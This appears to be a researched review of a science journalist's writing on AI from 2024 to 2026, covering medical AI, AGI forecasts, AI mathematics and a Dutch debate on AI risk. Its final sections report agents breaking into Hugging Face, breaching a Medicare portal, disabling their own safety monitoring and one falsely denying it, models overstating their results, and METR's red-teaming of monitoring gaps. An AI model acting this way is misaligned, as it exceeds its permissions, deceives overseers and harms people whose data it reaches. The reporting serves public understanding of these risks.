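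1. What did the system actually do? It learned to find patterns in scans that radiologists had labelled. Hoel Kervadec, who studies medical imaging, told Mols that these labels are more subjective than AI researchers think, because radiologists can disagree about what is tumour tissue.
2. How general is the result? Usually it covers one narrow task. In a 2022 competition, for instance, the programs only had to detect the eye disease glaucoma.
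3. Can I try it on my own examples? Hinton offered a forecast, so there was nothing to try. For a hospital, the equivalent is a test on its own patients.
4. If it is better than people, which people, and by how much? The best teams in the glaucoma competition did about as well as a group of eye specialists. That is impressive, but it is a draw.
5. How far does it take us towards real AI? Not very far, though it can still be useful. With too few radiologists, a program that handles the easy scans is welcome.
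6. How robust is it? This was the weak point. A different scanner or scanning protocol can change a program's conclusions when it should make no difference.

Mols concluded that no radiologist had become superfluous and that there was a shortage of them. He was right that Hinton's five years had passed without the result Hinton expected. But he had himself reported in 2023 that Denmark's breast cancer screening programme was using an AI system in place of one of the two radiologists who check each mammogram, so radiologists had lost part of their work.

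His article also warrants some of the scepticism he recommends. He wrote it for the university where all three of his interviewees work. One of them, Evangelos Kanoulas, founded a company whose software analyses tumour tissue, and told Mols that the software performs slightly better than the best human experts. Mols does add that no hospital was using it in clinical practice yet.

Two years later, the comparison with doctors favours AI more strongly. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported that its system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. Marcus's fourth question applies here too, because these physicians were generalists.

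### Is AGI near?

In the guide, Mols called the claim that we are close to AGI "nonsense", mainly because he thought people had countless cognitive abilities that AI could not come near. He cited the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, who said that even the most advanced AI was far from solving problems that four-year-olds solve with ease. He also went back to the 1955 proposal that launched the field, whose goals were to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. Mols thought none of these goals had been fully met, and that there had been little progress on concepts or on reasoning about cause and effect.

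On 24 September 2024, Mols moderated a panel called *The Paradox of Artificial Intelligence* at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, before more than 200 young researchers and some 25 laureates. The subtitle described AI as smarter than a grandmaster but more ignorant than a toddler. The panel discussed how human and machine learning differ, and how systems like ChatGPT will affect education. The panellists included Celeste Kidd of Berkeley and Brigitte Röder of Hamburg, psychologists who study human learning; Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University; and Eric Schulz, who directs an institute for human-centred AI in Munich.

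According to the announcement, children are curious, explore the world by themselves and need only a few examples to learn something. Its description of AI as "on the verge of matching top radiologists" is more optimistic than Kervadec's remark in Mols's hospital article that "we are far from being there". Mols's report on the panel, *The Paradox of Artificial Intelligence* (Mols, 2024), came out on 20 November, the day he posted the hospital article on his blog.

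The comparison with toddlers is a fair point about how AI learns, but Mols defined AGI by what a system can do. A machine that needs a million times more examples than a child could still meet that definition if those examples were available.

By late 2026 AI had come much closer to it. One measure is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported 41.3% for its new model, which still failed on most of the projects. Self-improvement has also advanced, but unevenly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One achieved 15%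 of the human method's gain and the other 2%.

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). Both have a commercial interest in the subject, so Mols's advice to follow the money applies to them. But if Legg is right, AGI will have arrived less than four years after the guide appeared, which most people would call near. Mols had good reasons in 2024 to doubt that AGI was near, but not to call the claim nonsense.

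His statement about the goals of 1955 is also outdated. Machines now use language fluently and solve mathematical problems that used to be reserved for people. He repeated that every AI application is the work of people. People still decide what to build, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. He also stated as fact that the goal of AI technology is to complement people, not to replace them, but this is more his own wish than a description of the industry. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

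The advice on reading the news has lasted better. Mols was right that AI would not fade away. He was also right to warn that a high score on a test made for people does not prove that a machine has the ability being tested, and that results often get worse when the questions or surroundings change. Journalists can now apply his sceptical questions to AI models' claims about their own work too, because both models in the Epoch AI experiment wrote reports that overstated what they had achieved.

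## Writing on AI and its risks, 2025 and 2026

Mols still works as a freelancer, under the name ClearScience42. The newsroom of the Heidelberg Laureate Forum credits him with 25 years of experience, more than 700 articles and 13 books, of which *Slim, slimmer, slimst* is the latest. The panel he moderated at the forum in September 2024 seems to be his most recent well-documented stage appearance. Since then, his writing has been the easiest way to follow his work.

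His outlets in 2025 and 2026 include the ACM, NRC, the Dutch-language science site Beste-ID and I/O Magazine, which covers computing research in the Netherlands. In October 2025 I/O Magazine published his article on a working group that examines ethical problems in computing research and a centre in Delft that turns ethical principles into design guidelines (I/O Magazine, 2025). The April 2026 issue also lists him as a contributor (I/O Magazine, 2026). In his latest traceable piece, an essay dated 30 September 2026, he argues against what he calls AI doom thinking.

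Some of this work updates Mols's earlier judgements. In his 2024 guide to AI news, he saw little progress on reasoning about cause and effect. In April 2025 he reported on "liquid networks", which can learn to associate causes with effects and therefore suit robots. Daniela Rus, who directs the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told him that the problem with an ordinary network in her laboratory's self-driving car was that it used the whole image, including roadside bushes and trees. She contrasted this with human drivers, who look at the horizon and the edges of the road.

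### Democracy, work and energy

Two of Mols's ACM reports from that spring come from the February 2025 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Boston. In the first, *AI Risks for Democracy, the Economy, and Civil Rights* in Communications of the ACM, he gives his own opinion only in the opening, where he writes that talk of an "AI race" had dominated since January, when the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its model R1, and that the debate about AI's real effects on society had faded into the background. The rest of the article reports what three speakers said.

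Tina Eliassi-Rad, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, said that democracy had declined worldwide for ten years and that AI makes it less stable when it amplifies false information. She described a feedback loop in which algorithms that recommend products and news affect the economy, regulation and social norms, which in turn affect the algorithms. She did not expect regulation to be enough and called education "the real safeguard". But education reaches only the users and doesn't change what the companies' algorithms recommend, which is where her loop starts.

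The economist Daron Acemoglu wanted institutions to step in. By his figures, automation since 1980 had brought disappointing productivity growth, and about half of the American population had seen little improvement in their position on the labour market. As an alternative to "machine intelligence", he proposed "machine usefulness", meaning machines that extend what workers can do and let them take on new and more sophisticated tasks. This is close to the Turing tango of Mols's 2012 book, but Acemoglu added that the free market would not produce such machines by itself.

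The writer Cory Doctorow talked about power, saying that apps for hiring American nurses look up their credit data and offer lower wages to those with more debt. He also thought AI could not do people's jobs, though a salesman might still persuade their boss that it could. He said that expecting more data and computing power to produce human reasoning was like breeding faster horses and hoping for a locomotive. The agents' results on the Remote Labor Index show that this comparison has dated quickly, but his point about the nurses does not depend on it.

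The second report, *AI in the Era of Climate Change* in Communications of the ACM, is about whether AI will raise or lower energy consumption on balance. Priya Donti of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listed ways to save energy with AI, such as forecasting the output of wind and solar power, finding methane leaks and replacing slow climate models with faster approximations. She warned that people often use something more once it becomes more efficient, so total consumption can still rise. Elke Weber, a psychologist at Princeton, hoped AI could help consumers by giving them information when they make a decision, or by setting sensible defaults in their homes.

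Eric Masanet of the University of California, Santa Barbara, has studied data centres for twenty years. The centres' energy consumption grew fast until about 2010, then levelled off until about 2018 as hardware and software became more efficient. Since the arrival of large language models, he has lacked the data for a good estimate because companies reveal little about their servers and cooling. He and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory still made a projection. Mols reports that they expected AI data centres' share of American energy use to grow from 4.4% in 2024 to between 6.7% and 12% in 2028.

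These figures need a correction. In the laboratory's report, they are shares of electricity, not of all energy, and they cover all data centres, not only those for AI. The report's starting year is 2023. Electricity is only part of a country's energy use, so a reader who takes the article literally will overestimate the share several times over.

Mols leaves the question of the balance open in the report, apart from the subheading's statement that AI data centres will use more energy in the near term. He answered a broader version of the question five months later.

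### When the parrot began to think

On 13 October 2025 Beste-ID published Mols's essay *Toen de papegaai begon te denken* ("When the parrot began to think"), which looked back on almost three years of ChatGPT. By then more than 700 million people were using it every week. Pessimists saw an unreliable babbling machine that makes people stupid and lazy, while optimists thought humanlike AI was close. Mols wanted to know what scientists had learned over those years.

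Mols first rejects the term "stochastic parrot", which critics use to imply that language models only repeat patterns in text without understanding. He accepts that the models still work by predicting the next piece of text. He finds it most interesting that arithmetic, mathematics, reasoning and programming emerged from this training, although nobody had explicitly built them in. Developers then taught the models to write out their reasoning step by step, which reduced logical errors, and to use calculators and search engines, which reduced factual errors. They also trained the models on images, sound and computer code.

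His main evidence comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school pupils. Models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Mols argues that a babbling machine or "plagiarism robot" could not have done this. This is a good argument against simple copying, because the organisers set new problems every year and contestants have to produce complete proofs. It does not rule out a weaker version of the parrot theory, in which a model recombines familiar techniques without understanding them. But human contestants also train on old problems and recombine techniques, so defending this version would require a test that people pass and models fail.

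Mols's view of AI had changed considerably since 2010, when he used the word "babbling" in the headline of an article on the Turing test. In 2012 he told a TEDxDelft audience that computers were not creative, but in the essay he writes that neither intelligence nor creativity is uniquely human. He distinguishes creativity with a capital C, such as Kafka's or Einstein's, from everyday creativity, and credits the models only with the everyday kind. He also sees a benefit in their tendency to invent things, because a model that quickly makes strange connections is a useful sparring partner, though a poor source of facts.

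Mols still thought the models had clear limits. They had hardly any grasp of the physical world or of knowledge that nobody had written down. They had no internal model of how the world works and only a limited ability to plan, reason, and think about concepts and causes. He added "for now, at least"; most of his earlier statements about what computers cannot do had no such reservation.

Mols advises correcting an imperfect answer when that is quicker than searching for a perfect one, keeping up one's own essential skills, and not rejecting the technology because of its mistakes. This is sensible for everyday tasks in which the user can recognise an error, but it works less well for beginners in a subject, who can't tell which part needs correcting.

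Mols ends the essay by predicting that the benefits will far outweigh the drawbacks, as they did with the computer and the internet. He mentions high energy use and illegally obtained training material as fair criticisms but does not weigh them against anything. His own reporting complicates the comparison with the internet. In May 2025 he recalled that people once hailed social media as a force for connection and better democracy, and quoted Sarita Schoenebeck of the University of Michigan, who now found the harms "very urgent and growing".

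### A superhuman mathematician

The Olympiad result raised the question of how far AI could go in mathematics. The Princeton computer scientist Sanjeev Arora discussed this at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum in September 2025, and Mols wrote about his ideas for the ACM in December. Arora thinks mathematics is the first field in which evidence of superintelligence is likely to appear. He imagines the set of all possible theorems, of which humans have proved only some. A superhuman AI mathematician could prove more of them than humans have.

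The route Arora proposed relies on proof checking. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. At the time, people did most of the work of translating proofs into Lean, but he expected AI to take it over very soon. A later abstract from Princeton University, *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?*, describes how a model might then improve itself. The method combines reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, with data that the model generates and a checker that verifies its proofs. In the simplest version, the model tries many proofs, the checker rejects the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. It can then attempt harder problems without needing a human to supply the answers.

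This responds to one of the two common doubts that Arora questioned in *Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?*, that AI cannot get beyond the human work it learned from. The other doubt concerns Gödel's theorem and related results about the limits of computation, including Turing's 1936 proof, which Mols had explained in *Turings tango*. But these limits don't prevent AI from surpassing human mathematicians, who have no method that settles every question either.

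Arora's definition has a weakness, because a simple program can print endless true but trivial theorems, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3, and soon produce more than the entire mathematical literature contains. The interesting standard is whether AI can prove things that mathematicians care about and have failed to prove. Harris (2025) reported on the same forum in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?* and noted that Microsoft researchers had already put mathematicians among the forty occupations that generative AI was most likely to affect.

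AI met that harder standard within a year. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) pointed out that Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. It found no world-beating breakthrough among the new AI results, though some matched work in professional journals. In May, Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Nature* that mathematicians had begun to see glimpses of original thought, with models making surprising connections between different parts of mathematics.

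In July, Anthropic's model Fable disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture held that if a transformation built from polynomials has the same non-zero Jacobian determinant, a measure of local stretching, everywhere, then another polynomial transformation can undo it. Fable found a counterexample by itself. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, the mathematician Terence Tao thought it "highly unlikely" that brute force had found it. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

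Arora was therefore right about where to look. Mols treated these ideas sympathetically, thirteen years after saying that computers would never invent new mathematics. This time, events moved faster than the article suggested.

### The Dutch alarm of September 2026

His first article of 2026 was about people who spend little time worrying about AI. On 12 January NRC published his interview with Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist in Utrecht who has done fieldwork in countries such as India, Brazil and Bangladesh for more than twenty years. She told him that AI had become ordinary there within months. A shopkeeper in Kigali uses it to write product information, and a student in Bengaluru uses it to translate homework. People see it as extra help where human help is scarce. Her observations are a useful correction to a debate about American and Chinese companies, though people who find a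 tool useful every day can still be exposed to its wider risks.

In the Netherlands the worry peaked eight months later. In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment there, agreed and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Walraven (2026) recounts in *Doomerism does not dominate the AI debate by coincidence* how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued for a slower pace of AI development, partly because AI agents from OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

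Dutch television covered the story immediately. EenVandaag's *Verliezen we de controle over AI?* (2026) quoted the AI expert Jarno Duursma, who said even he found it scary. On 10 September Alexander Klöpping, a technology commentator and regular talk-show guest, discussed the possible end of humanity on the programme *Eva*. According to his critics, he said that the agents had consulted one another against their instructions and had "panicked" at the idea that people might find out.

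Those critics replied on 18 September in an open letter, Vrij Nederland's *AI-specialisten* (2026). The eleven signatories included the professors Felienne Hermans, Antal van den Bosch and Iris van Rooij, as well as software developers, philosophers and a journalist. They complained that Klöpping gets to explain a contested technical subject to a mass audience without the right expertise and almost unchallenged. They also noted that television is good for his brand. That is fair, but the signatories also advertise several books of their own beneath the letter, one from that same week and two due in October.

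The letter in Vrij Nederland makes three main points. The first is that nobody has ever justified the 10% figure. The second is that an agent depends on ordinary infrastructure, such as a network connection, which people can monitor and close. The third is that a machine cannot panic, because panic is something people feel in the heart, lungs or belly.

The first point is right about the number. Hubinger's figure and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% within thirty years are both personal judgements, not calculations. But that does not make the risk small. The second point assumes that people notice in time what an agent is doing.

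The third point is the weakest. van Oostendorp (2026), in *Kunnen bots in paniek raken?*, objected that the letter simply asserts that panic requires a body. Panic can also spread through a crowd as people perceive that others are nervous. He agreed that nobody had proved that bots feel panic, but he thought such events were very hard to explain without human metaphors, which people also use when they say a lawnmower refuses to start. Whether an agent can do damage also depends little on what it feels.

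Another critic, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, argued in *Nu het AI-monster zich tegen de maker keert* (2026) that the risks people had warned about for years were already daily reality for many. Ilyaz Nasrullah, one of the eleven signatories, went on the radio a week after the letter. According to Dit is de Dag's *Bangmakerij over AI is onterecht zegt deze schrijver* (2026), he thinks people overestimate AI and that the danger lies in those behind the technology.

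### The conjuring trick

Mols did not sign the letter, but his essay *De goocheltruc van het AI-doemdenken* ("The conjuring trick of AI doom thinking") makes a similar argument. Beste-ID published it in its Salon section, and Baijens (2026) reproduced the opening on the site's news page under the same title. The opening is only three paragraphs long, and Mols may well answer some of the objections to it in the rest of the essay.

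Mols argues that the image of AI escaping human control draws attention away from the people, organisations and companies that determine what AI can and may do. The trick in the title is presumably this misdirection, like a conjurer's. He thinks much of the reporting on OpenAI's "hacking" agents (his quotation marks) gave the impression that the agents had become too clever to control, which fed the fear that AI threatens human survival.

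He places that fear in a long tradition. In 1947 the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave the name "Frankenstein complex" to the persistent idea that artificial beings turn against their makers. Asimov's answer was his laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. Mols is interested in how Asimov treated safety mainly as a matter of designing robots to behave safely. Mols had already questioned the fear of robots in *Hallo robot*, but here he criticizes something more specific, the way the fear shifts attention from the makers to the machine.

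Part of this is clearly right, since OpenAI chose to build the agents, gave them their tasks and decided how closely to watch them. METR (October 2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, examined the monitoring in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Two researchers found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring, and found that when their testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring the training runs in which models learn by trial and error. The letter in *Vrij Nederland* had asked whether the agents had really escaped or whether good monitoring was missing, and OpenAI's monitoring did have gaps.

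But companies do not fully determine what AI can do, and Mols had explained why a year earlier. In the parrot essay, he was impressed that the models had developed skills that nobody had explicitly put into them. Unwanted behaviour can emerge in the same way. Developers train a language model on examples and rewards, test how it behaves, and correct the problems they find. They have no equivalent of the laws built into the brains of Asimov's robots. Nobody yet has a design that reliably makes AI safe, though it is reasonable to call safety a design problem.

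OpenAI provided evidence of this three weeks after the essay. In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, ABC News (October 2026) reported two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning too stubborn a pursuit of the task, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The cases do not show that an agent wanted to escape, but the company with the best access to these systems could not fully explain their conduct, which makes it hard to prevent.

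Asimov introduced the Frankenstein complex in *Little Lost Robot*, a story about a research station in space where people have ordered robots with a weakened first law because ordinary robots kept interfering with dangerous work. One of the modified robots hides among identical ones and deceives the people looking for it. People lose control of the robot because of their own decision about its design.

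The same event can therefore involve both human responsibility, because someone should have acted differently, and loss of control, because no one can still stop what is happening. In 1986 the reactor at Chernobyl ran out of control because of a flawed design and bad decisions, and the people responsible for both could not stop it. The same combination occurred on a much smaller scale in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the Australian public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The agent should not have accessed the portal, but people were at fault for the long delay.

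Mols's claim about attention could be true even if the danger is real. Walraven's account gives it some support. The weeks of alarm ended in a meeting at the White House, where the heads of the AI companies agreed to a text of little more than 300 words, with vague promises to regulate themselves. Fear that leads only to such promises is convenient for the industry. Walraven also thinks the fear draws attention away from the damage that AI already does to the environment.

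In *Als AI één kans op vijf heeft om ons te vernietigen*, Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the organisation AI Safety Connect, takes the fear seriously, directs it at the people in charge, and calls for cooperation between the United States and China. He sees a strong starting point in Amodei's proposals for outside assessors inside AI companies, limits tied to what models can do, and common standards, but adds that this cannot come from one company alone. In Australia, the prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began to prepare stricter rules. News that an agent had exceeded its limits put the company under more scrutiny there.
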